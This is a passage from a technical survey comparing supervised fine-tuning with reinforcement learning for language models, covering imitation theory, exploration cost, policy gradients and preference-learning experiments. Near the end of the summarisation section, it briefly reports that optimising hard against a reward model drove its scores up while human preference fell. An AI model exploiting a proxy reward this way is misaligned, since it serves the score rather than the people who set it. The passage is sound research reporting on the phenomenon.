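Interaction can also reduce what the student needs to represent. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) describe a method that queries the expert along the student's own attempts. The student only has to represent the expert's value function, which is the reward the expert would go on to collect after each possible next step. For example, an expert's intricate habit of choosing between synonyms is hard to copy exactly, but if the synonyms are equally good, they have the same value and the student doesn't need to learn the habit. They prove that no method restricted to a fixed set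 of demonstrations can, in general, succeed by representing the value function alone.

### Experts who slip

The length-free guarantee also assumes that the expert's behaviour is what the developer wants. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who slips with probability η at each step, where the goal is to match that expert without the slips. Plain SFT would learn to slip at the same rate. Even if the developer knows how often slips occur and what they look like, and corrects the loss for them, the number of demonstrations may have to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps.

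In the worst case, a slip leads to a situation that the careful expert would never be in. A demonstration then shows the correct path to the end only if it contains no slips, which happens with probability (1 − η)ᵀ. For η = 0.05, this is one demonstration in 169 when T is 100, and about one in 2 × 10²² when T is 1,000.

If the learner writes the text and the expert only advises on each step, a slip by the expert spoils one piece of advice without changing the text. Sriraman and colleagues prove that a number of rounds proportional to T² is then enough if the developer knows the noise. Even with unknown noise, the number of rounds does not depend on length if the careful expert would always take the same action in a given situation and the slips are neither too frequent nor concentrated on one wrong action.

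They tested this on small models that had to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after division by 7. At each token, the expert had a 0.2 probability of making an error from which it never recovered. The models learned nothing from this expert through either SFT or standard on-policy distillation. Their own variants, in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling while the expert gives feedback, reached perfect accuracy.

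Learning from the student's own text can also be inefficient. If the expert reveals only how probable it finds the token that the student chose, the student may have to try many of the thousands of possible tokens before finding the one the expert prefers, whereas expert-written text shows that preference immediately. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that with this kind of feedback, learning from the student's text can require substantially more data. They measure success by the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the direction that penalises the student for writing what the expert wouldn't. Learning from expert-written text achieves the best possible rate on this measure, provided the expert gives a reasonable probability to everything the student might write.

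This is consistent with the result about the expert with one-line solutions, because closeness to an expert and reward are different measures. A student that writes out every step is far from that expert even if its answers are always right. Liu and colleagues also construct a case in which common on-policy objectives keep selecting a bad policy, because those objectives score a better policy by how it would act in situations that only the bad one reaches.

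### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

All these guarantees limit how far a model falls short of an expert, but a model that imitates several experts can also do better than they do. Suppose that many experts each answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and that the other 40% is spread evenly over ten mistakes. A model that reproduces this mixture exactly gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each mistake 0.04. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, like the experts, but if it always gives its likeliest answer, it is right every time.

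Developers control this with the temperature, a number that the program divides the scores by before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the total to 1, so the model in the example would be right 96% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that sampling from an equal mixture of experts never beats the best expert if the probabilities are left unchanged, but that sampling at a low temperature can, because it acts as a majority vote.

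The vote can also combine different people's knowledge. Suppose two experts each know a different half of a subject and guess at random among ten possible answers in the other half, so each is right 55% of the time overall. In an equal mixture of the two, the right answer to any question has a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer has a probability of 0.05, so the most likely answer is always right.

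Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on human chess games from the website Lichess, restricting each model's data to players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. In the first model's games, the low temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, as expected if the model was avoiding blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Those players' moves varied less, which the paper says leaves less noise for a vote among them to remove.

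Removing noise from experts' answers is different from finding a method that none of them used. A low temperature makes the most common answer even more common. If only one expert in a hundred knows a better move, the model discards it, and if most experts share a misconception, the model repeats their mistake. Choosing the popular move at each turn can still produce a game that nobody has played, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

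### What exploration costs

Exploration can reveal information that no expert's behaviour contains. Foster, Block and Misra give a deliberately artificial example in which a learner must work out which of two policies an expert follows. One situation would immediately reveal the answer, but the expert never enters it, so demonstrations don't include it. Nothing in DAgger directs the learner there either, whereas a learner that seeks out informative situations needs only a few attempts to identify the policy.

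If each answer that a language model samples during RL uses a certain strategy with probability p, then n independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the strategy at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is the probability of a correct answer, researchers call this quantity pass@N, with N as the number of samples.

| Answers sampled | p = 0.001 | p = one in a billion |
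|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.0001% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 0.0003% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | almost 100% | 95.0% |

Sampling a few thousand answers is practical for many tasks. Three billion answers of 1,000 tokens each would total three trillion tokens for a single prompt. The formula gives the number of samples needed for the first success, after which RL can make the strategy more likely, so that later successes take fewer samples. Before then, every answer fails and gets the same reward, so the rewards can't steer training towards the missing strategy. Training on other prompts may still raise p, which the formula treats as fixed.

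In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) examine whether a better algorithm could avoid this requirement. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimal policy makes any answer more likely than it is under the base model, where RL starts. This is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one. For a pass-or-fail reward and a weak drift penalty, it is close to 1/p.

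In their simplified setting, training adjusts only the last layer of the model. They prove that any algorithm in this setting must either have a large share of all possible answers scored or draw a number of samples that grows with this coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the drift penalty. The proof uses a case where one good answer is hidden among many, with no clue to where it is.

A better algorithm can still reduce the number of answers that need scoring. Theirs draws many answers and requests scores only for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. This helps when scoring requires a person or a slow proof checker, but the model still has to generate all the answers.

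Even if the search finds a strategy that works, the optimal policy may hardly ever use it because of the drift penalty. In the formula for the optimal policy in the section on comparisons, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e^(1/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A strategy that starts with a probability of one in a thousand would rise to 96%, but one that starts at one in a billion would only reach about 0.002%.

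Checking intermediate steps reduces the number of attempts much more. Suppose the one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer comes from three steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. If a verifier can check each step, and the model can resume from the last correct one, it needs about 3,000 attempts on average instead of a billion. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove an improvement of this kind, in which the computation needed depends on how well the base model covers individual steps rather than whole answers. Their result requires an extra assumption about which policies the model can represent.

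A demonstration can also make a rare answer easier to find. The probability of sampling one exact answer is e^(−L), where L is its cross-entropy loss, so one in a billion corresponds to a loss of 20.7 and one in a thousand to a loss of 6.9. If SFT lowers the loss from 20.7 to 6.9, the model needs a millionth as many samples on average to produce the answer, but someone must already know the answer to write the demonstration.

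## Theory: objectives that have no usable gradient

After a model produces a correct answer, training still has to turn that passing result into a change in the model's parameters. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives that change directly, but a test result has no such gradient. This is the basis of the third complaint about SFT, that its loss is only a substitute for the real goal.

### Where the chain of derivatives breaks

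A language model's parameters determine a score for each token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks a token. This repeats until the answer is complete, and then a checker returns 1 or 0. By the chain rule, the derivative of the result is the product of the derivatives of these steps, so if any step has a derivative of zero, the whole product is zero.

Suppose a model is completing a function that should add two numbers, and gives "+" a probability of 0.30 and "−" a probability of 0.70. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "+" if the number is below 0.30. If it draws 0.52, it writes "−" and the test fails. Raising the probability of "+" to 0.31 makes no difference, because 0.52 still leads to "−". For this draw, the test score stays at 0 until the probability of "+" passes 0.52, then jumps to 1. The derivative is therefore zero on both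 sides of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump. Always writing the most likely token instead of sampling only moves the jump to 0.50. The test score can't be differentiated with respect to the token either, because there are no characters partway between "+" and "−".

The average over many draws behaves better. If "+" is the only right choice, the pass rate equals its probability, which rises smoothly from 0.30 to 0.31. In general, the expected reward for a prompt x is

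J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y and r(y) is the checker's result. Every term changes smoothly with the parameters, so J does have a gradient. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and nobody can check them all.

Even this difficulty disappears if there is only one right answer and the developer knows it. The model can compute the probability p of that answer without sampling, and training could maximise p directly, so using −log p instead is a choice. The difficulty remains when many answers are right and only a checker can recognise them, or when the model writes out its reasoning first, since countless lines of reasoning can lead to the same final answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL in such cases as a workaround for sampling that cannot be differentiated.

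### What cross-entropy measures instead

SFT replaces the checker with a reference answer and minimises −log p. If the reference is correct, the two goals agree at zero loss, where the model always gives the right answer. They also stay close when the loss is small. Since log p is never greater than p − 1, the pass rate is at least 1 minus the loss on the whole answer, so an average loss of 0.05 guarantees a pass rate of at least 95%. When the loss is 1 or more, this bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing.

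When models are further from a perfect fit, the loss and the pass rate can rank them in opposite orders. Suppose two models each answer two questions.

| | Probability of the right answer, question 1 | Question 2 | Expected accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 3.51 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Model A is right more often, but its loss is almost three times as high. Nearly all of that loss comes from the second question, where the logarithm turns a probability of 0.001 into a loss of 6.91. Raising that probability to 0.01 would reduce the mean loss by 1.15 but raise expected accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

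*Select and Improve* (2026) notes that although SFT maximises the log-likelihood, researchers mainly evaluate models by their expected reward. By that standard A is better. If the model could try each question ten times and a checker picked out any correct answer, B would solve 97% of the questions and A about half. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects the two standards with the identity

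−log p = Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ / k

where k runs from 1 upwards and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Expected reward counts only the first term, the failure of a single attempt. Cross-entropy therefore gives extra weight to rare successes, which can be useful or harmful depending on how people will use the model.

The loss can also improve while the pass rate gets worse, because the loss depends only on the probability of the reference's exact wording. Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up a list. It writes a correct loop with probability 0.5, a correct call to the built-in sum function with probability 0.3, and a faulty program with probability 0.2. If the reference uses the built-in function, the loss is 1.20, although the model passes 80% of the time. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.92 and the pass rate drops to 50%.

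More reference solutions for each prompt would narrow this gap, because SFT would reward several correct programs. Using the logarithm of the total probability of all correct programs as the objective would close it, but identifying those programs requires a checker.

### A gradient that does not pass through the checker

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of the expected reward from sampled answers. The derivation starts with J. The checker's result for a given text does not depend on the model's parameters, so only the probabilities change:

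∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y | x)

This is still a sum over every possible answer. Sampling can estimate it only if each term contains the factor π(y | x), which makes the sum an average over the model's own answers. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, provides this factor. Rearranged, it says that ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting that gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

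where E is the average over answers that the model writes. Training samples N answers, has the checker score them, and averages r(y) ∇log π(y | x). On average, this estimate equals the true gradient.

The REINFORCE gradient doesn't include the derivative of r, so the score can come from a compiler, a proof checker or a person. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, cite REINFORCE as a method for computing gradients of a non-differentiable expected reward. The gradient multiplies r by ∇log π(y | x), the direction in which SFT would move the model if y were a demonstration. With rewards of 0 and 1, each REINFORCE update is an SFT update on the model's own passing answers, multiplied by the fraction of answers that passed.

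Failed answers can also contribute to the gradient estimate if we subtract a constant b from every reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the model's answers is the gradient of their total probability, which is always 1, so the average is zero. If nine out of ten answers pass and b is 0.9, each passing answer gets a weight of 0.1 and the failing one gets −0.9. The negative weight directly lowers the probability of the failed answer, and subtracting b usually makes the estimate less noisy.

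The estimate can still be poor. It is zero for any prompt where every sampled answer fails, and even a successful attempt yields only one number. If one wrong line makes a 1,000-token proof fail, every token receives the same score, whereas a demonstration provides a target for each token.

Some researchers instead make the text continuous. Gumbel-softmax, a method from 2016, adds random noise to the model's token scores and applies softmax at a chosen temperature. This produces a mixture of tokens, such as 70% "+" and 30% "−", that derivatives can pass through. The scorer must be differentiable and accept mixtures. A reward model can process a blend of the vectors that represent two tokens, but a Python interpreter can't run a program whose operator is a mixture.

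The resulting gradient is also biased, because the scorer evaluates mixtures that never appear in a real answer. Suppose a reward model gives "+" a score of 1, "−" a score of 0, and a mixture containing a fraction w of "+" a score of w². If the language model samples real tokens and picks "+" with probability p, the expected reward is p, which has a slope of 1. If the mixture uses the probabilities as its weights, the reward is p², which has a slope of 1.4 at p = 0.7. Lowering the temperature in Gumbel-softmax brings the mixtures closer to real tokens and reduces the bias, but makes the gradients noisier.

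### The factor between the two gradients

REINFORCE can train a model on the goal itself, but the gradient of that goal can be very small. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, with probability p and its own score z. By the softmax formula, p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), which is the gradient of the expected reward. The gradient of log p is this quantity divided by p, or 1 − p.

| Probability of the correct answer | Expected reward: p(1 − p) | SFT: 1 − p | Ratio |
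|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The effect accumulates over training. If only the correct answer's score changes and the step size is 1, SFT takes 6 steps to raise p from 0.01 to above 0.5, while following the gradient of the expected reward takes about 110. If p starts at one in a million, SFT takes 15 steps and following the expected-reward gradient takes about a million. These figures assume the exact gradient, so they leave out the added difficulty of finding a correct answer by sampling.

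Common optimisers rescale their updates, which can compensate if every gradient is small, but they do not remove the difference in weight between prompts in the same batch. Training on expected reward gives the most weight to prompts where the model already succeeds fairly often, whereas SFT gives the most weight to prompts where the reference answer is unlikely.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each image has one correct label and there is no text to sample, so researchers can train the same network either with cross-entropy or with REINFORCE and a reward of 1 for the right label. Cross-entropy improved steadily, but REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. Both methods had the same labels, so the difference cannot come from extra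 information in the data.

The paper's method, MaxRL, changes one operation in REINFORCE. It divides the sum over passing answers by the number that passed instead of the number sampled, which removes the multiplication by the pass rate. At a pass rate of p = 0.01, standard RL weights a prompt's gradient by 1, while maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate weights it by 100. MaxRL weights it by about 15 with 16 samples and 72 with 128. GRPO, a widely used RL method that divides rewards by their standard deviation across a prompt's answers, weights it by about 10.

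On ImageNet, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy when it had enough samples. In mathematics training with two Qwen3 models, it matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. The factor of p therefore comes from the objective, and RL can largely avoid it. But MaxRL, unlike SFT, still needs at least one sampled answer to pass.

### Using likelihood as the reward

The choice between p and log p also arises in RL. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let a model write its reasoning, then calculated the probability that the model would follow it with the reference answer. They used either this probability or its logarithm as the reward, which removes the need for a verifier. The gradient for the log version has two parts, a REINFORCE term for the reasoning and an ordinary SFT term for the reference answer.

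The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. For greedy accuracy, the model always picks its most likely token, and for sampled accuracy, it draws tokens at a temperature of 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of the reference answer |
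|---|---|---|---|
| RL, reward 1 or 0 | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| RL, probability as reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| RL, log-probability as reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| SFT on the answers, without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

The log reward produced a model like model B above. It kept some probability on the right answer when its first choice was wrong, which lowered perplexity but made random draws less reliable. Greedy accuracy hardly differed among the three rewards, so turning off random sampling mostly removes this disadvantage. SFT's low scores are weak evidence about its loss, because that model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

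The rewards differed much more clearly on long answers. If each token in a 200-token proof has a probability of one third, the proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵. A reward that small provides practically no signal, but its natural logarithm is about −220 and still shows which reasoning made the proof more likely. On a set of mathematical proofs, the probability reward left the Llama model's perplexity at 3.62, while the log reward lowered it to 3.04, the same as SFT. However, the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so the method had effectively turned into SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could keep the reasoning long, but only with worse results.

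### SFT as a reward for copying

The policy-gradient identity also works in the other direction. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the SFT update for a demonstration y\* as an average over the model's own answers:

∇log π(y\* | x) = E[(1[y = y\*] / π(y | x)) ∇log π(y | x)]

Only the exact demonstration contributes to the average, and dividing by its probability cancels the probability of writing it. The implied reward is 1/π(y\* | x) for an exact copy (like the 5 for answer A in the earlier example) and 0 for any other answer, even a correct one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that SFT is a special case of RL.

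This equivalence applies only to the gradients. As in that example, the supposed reward averages 1 however good or bad the model is, so there is nothing to maximise. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT more simply, as training on a fixed dataset in which every answer has a reward of 1. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT implicitly learns a reward for every token. The paper recovers this reward from the trained model and uses it for further RL. SFT therefore doesn't correspond to one particular reward, and calling it RL adds no information about answers outside the dataset.

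Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weak generalisation to the factor 1/π, which they argue makes gradients excessively large when a demonstration is unlikely. But SFT trains on the demonstration directly instead of sampling answers until one matches, and its gradient on the correct token's score is 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1. The factor still affects how much weight unlikely tokens receive compared with likely ones, which could matter if many of the unlikely tokens are errors or arbitrary word choices.

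The proposed remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability p, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient on the token's score becomes p(1 − p), the same as for a reward of 1 for reproducing that token. Weighting whole answers by their probability would follow the derivation more closely but would hardly work, because the weights of long answers would be practically zero. For example, a 200-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

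Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On OlympiadBench, one of the five, SFT reduced the model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so the form of the loss made a large difference in this case.

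Whether the change helps depends on what the model already knows. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared ordinary SFT with a loss of −p per token, which has the same gradient as DFT. They estimated what the model already knew from the average probability it gave, before fine-tuning, to tokens in the training answers.

| Task and model | Typical token probability before training | Score before training | SFT, −log p | Loss of −p |
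|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.50 | 27.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

The puzzle result is what one would expect from the gradients. At p = 0.01, the −p loss has a hundredth of SFT's gradient, and the model did not learn to solve any of the puzzles. In mathematics, Li and colleagues also tried keeping the logarithm but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2, which raised the score to 38.2%, slightly higher than with −p. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens, which does not require an RL objective. When a model is already good at the subject, such tokens may be mostly noise, but on an unfamiliar task the model has to learn them.

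DFT can also drift. Zhu, Su and colleagues point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) that DFT gives the most weight to answers that are already likely, which makes them likelier still, so the model learns from a shrinking part of the data. LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4% before training on 10,000 medical questions, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised DFT's score to 42.0% but lowered SFT's to 31.0%, so the improvement depended on combining the penalty with DFT.

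### Filtered answers and a floor under the pass rate

A different link between SFT and RL applies when a checker has filtered the examples. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start with answers from a reference policy π_ref and keep only those that succeed. They rewrite the expected reward as an average over the reference policy's answers, weighting each by the ratio π/π_ref. No positive number is smaller than 1 plus its logarithm, so replacing the ratio u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound:

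J ≥ E_ref[r(y) log π(y | x)] + constant

The average on the right is, up to a constant factor, the SFT objective on the answers that passed. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate, which is a stronger justification than the algebraic resemblance between gradients. Without the additive constant, which depends only on the reference policy, the inequality would hold trivially for every model, because log-probabilities are never positive and pass rates are never negative.

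The lower bound equals the true pass rate when the model matches the reference policy, and usually becomes less accurate as the two diverge. Qin and Springenberg give an example with two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. A reference policy that chooses at random succeeds 75% of the time, and filtering out failures leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT copies these proportions and succeeds about 83% of the time, while the bound guarantees about 79%. For the best policy, which always pulls the right lever, the bound is minus infinity because that policy assigns zero probability to the successful left pulls in the filtered data.

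The left lever resembles an unreliable method that solves some problems by luck. The filter keeps its successes but discards the failures that show it is unreliable. If the developer then samples new attempts from the model, filters them and trains again, the model's success rate rises to 90%, then 94%. This loop uses the SFT loss at every round, but repeated sampling and scoring give it the main features of RL. With a single prompt and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, one round would be enough, because a model that fitted the filtered answers perfectly would produce only correct ones.

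Qin and Springenberg also propose giving each retained answer a weight that increases with its probability under the model relative to its probability under the reference policy. In the lever example, the model learns to always pull the right one. The weighting can also make a model concentrate on very few answers, so they limit the weights. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6%. The experiment also departed from the theory, because the examples came from a Gemini model whose probabilities were unavailable, so the starting Qwen model had to serve as the reference policy.

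## Experiments on preferences: demonstrations, comparisons and learned rewards

SFT on a good answer can also make worse answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* with OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose between two answers. They ran SFT on the preferred answers only. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers rose together, and rejected answers sometimes had higher log-probabilities than preferred ones.

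### How SFT can make a rejected answer likelier

Hong and colleagues attribute the rising probability of rejected answers to the lack of a term in cross-entropy that penalises them. This explains why nothing prevented the rise, but not what caused it. The likely cause is the network's shared parameters. The two answers in a pair usually respond to the same request in the same assistant-like tone, so an update that teaches the model this tone makes both more likely.

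A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model can continue a prompt with a preferred answer A, a rejected answer B or ordinary web text C. Each has a score of its own, and A and B also share a second score for the assistant-like tone, which adds to the first. One SFT step on A, with a step size of 1, has these effects:

| Text | Probability before | Change in own score | Change in shared score | Probability after |
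|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 0.01 | +0.99 | +0.98 | 0.15 |
| B, rejected | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.98 | 0.06 |
| C, web text | 0.98 | −0.98 | – | 0.79 |

The shared score rises by 0.98 because it receives the updates for both A and B, +0.99 and −0.01. B gains far more from the shared score than it loses on its own. The effect can reverse once the model has learned the tone. If the probabilities of A, B and C were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the next step would lower B's own score by 0.4 and raise the shared one by only 0.1. But real answers are long, so any particular one has a tiny probability even in a well-trained model, and the loss barely lowers its own score.

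A token-level analysis leads to the same conclusion. SFT on A directly lowers the probability of only one token in B, the first one that differs from A. Every later token in B follows text that does not occur in A, so training on A can change its probability only through shared parameters.

Some of the rise in the probability of rejected answers only means that the model has become more likely to write like an assistant than like a web page, which isn't a bad sign. The labels are also noisy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the AI company Anthropic collected the dataset, reports that the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so many rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. Still, the experiment shows that SFT on preferred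 answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to avoid the rejected ones.

Hong and colleagues propose adding a second term to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT − λ log σ(log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)]), where odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y))

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and P the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in their larger experiments, so the loss still gave SFT more weight than the comparison. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 48% of the comparisons after SFT, 51% after SFT and DPO, and 72% with the combined loss. The rejected answers were clearly useful here, but the DPO result may understate how well DPO can work. With Llama 2, the same sequence of SFT and DPO produced text that they could not evaluate, which suggests that the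 settings were poor.

### Summaries by imitation and by comparison

In the best-known early experiment on comparisons, by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred summaries from a small model trained with human feedback to those from a supervised model ten times its size. The models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The demonstrations were 123,169 posts, each summarised by the person who wrote it. For the comparisons, labellers hired and trained by OpenAI chose between two summaries about 65,000 times. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

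Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback got the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. SFT had therefore nearly matched the quality of its demonstrations, and the main problem was that they were not very good. One of them reads "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", although its author had written that this would be their first date ever.

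The comparison thus changed both the form of the data and whose standards the model learned. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations for other Reddit users, while the labellers followed OpenAI's instructions on what makes a good summary, and labellers also judged the final models. The human-feedback model also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. If the lengths had been equal, people would still have preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

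A test on news articles shows how much the choice of demonstrations matters. All the trained models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the news summary | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
| The news sites' own highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
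| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

A model trained with SFT on news summaries did slightly better than one trained with human feedback on Reddit summaries, though its summaries were much longer. Again, the SFT model came close to its examples, here the highlights from the news sites. But copying the first three sentences of each article beat both the SFT model and the highlights, and length was only part of the reason. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences to the highlights. In 13 cases the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article.

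The fairest test would have been to spend the same labellers' time on writing good demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but decided it would be too expensive, since collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours. The experiment therefore can't show whether an hour of comparing teaches a model more than an hour of writing.

Another method provides some evidence on whether RL itself was essential. Instead of training the supervised model further, one can sample many summaries from it and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. At the same average reward, labellers judged these summaries to be about as good as those from RL. The supervised model could therefore already write better summaries than it usually did, and the comparisons made it possible to identify them. RL makes such summaries more likely in a single attempt, which avoids sampling dozens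 or hundreds for every post.

The reward model was also sensitive to errors that cross-entropy treats like any other. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, close to the 84% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But it was less reliable when the edit made the summary shorter, scoring the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Optimising against a reward model also made its scores less reliable. As RL pushed an earlier reward model's score higher, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, until the scores and people's preferences moved in opposite directions.

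### From summaries to general instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes a single team of about 40 contractors who wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' answers and did most of the final judging. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, or 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 pairs or more. RL then used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

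The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. A separate group that had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the result did not depend on the contractors' individual tastes. The project's other well-known figures are less relevant to SFT. For instance, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time when answering from a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but that GPT-3 model had not been fine-tuned.

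InstructGPT received everything the SFT model had, plus the rankings and more training. RL on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times as much computation as SFT. OpenAI did not test what would have happened if the contractors had spent their ranking time writing more demonstrations. OpenAI also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so the baseline was not purely supervised. That selection probably made the baseline stronger and the measured advantage of RL smaller.

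The choice of fine-tuning examples can also matter a lot. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on the contractors' far smaller set of demonstrations, and the T0 model won 26.8%. These win rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate also corresponds to a gap of 1.0, so replacing unsuitable examples with suitable ones improved the model about as much as adding comparisons and RL did.

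FLAN and T0 mostly contain tasks whose answers a program can easily grade, such as classification. OpenAI's customers more often asked for open-ended writing and ideas.

People's overall preference for a model can also hide how well it meets separate aims. On a test with prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, the SFT model was the least toxic of the models compared, but raters also liked its answers least. OpenAI suspected that the answers were very short or degenerate. The contractors had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

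### One reward for two aims

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and saw two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

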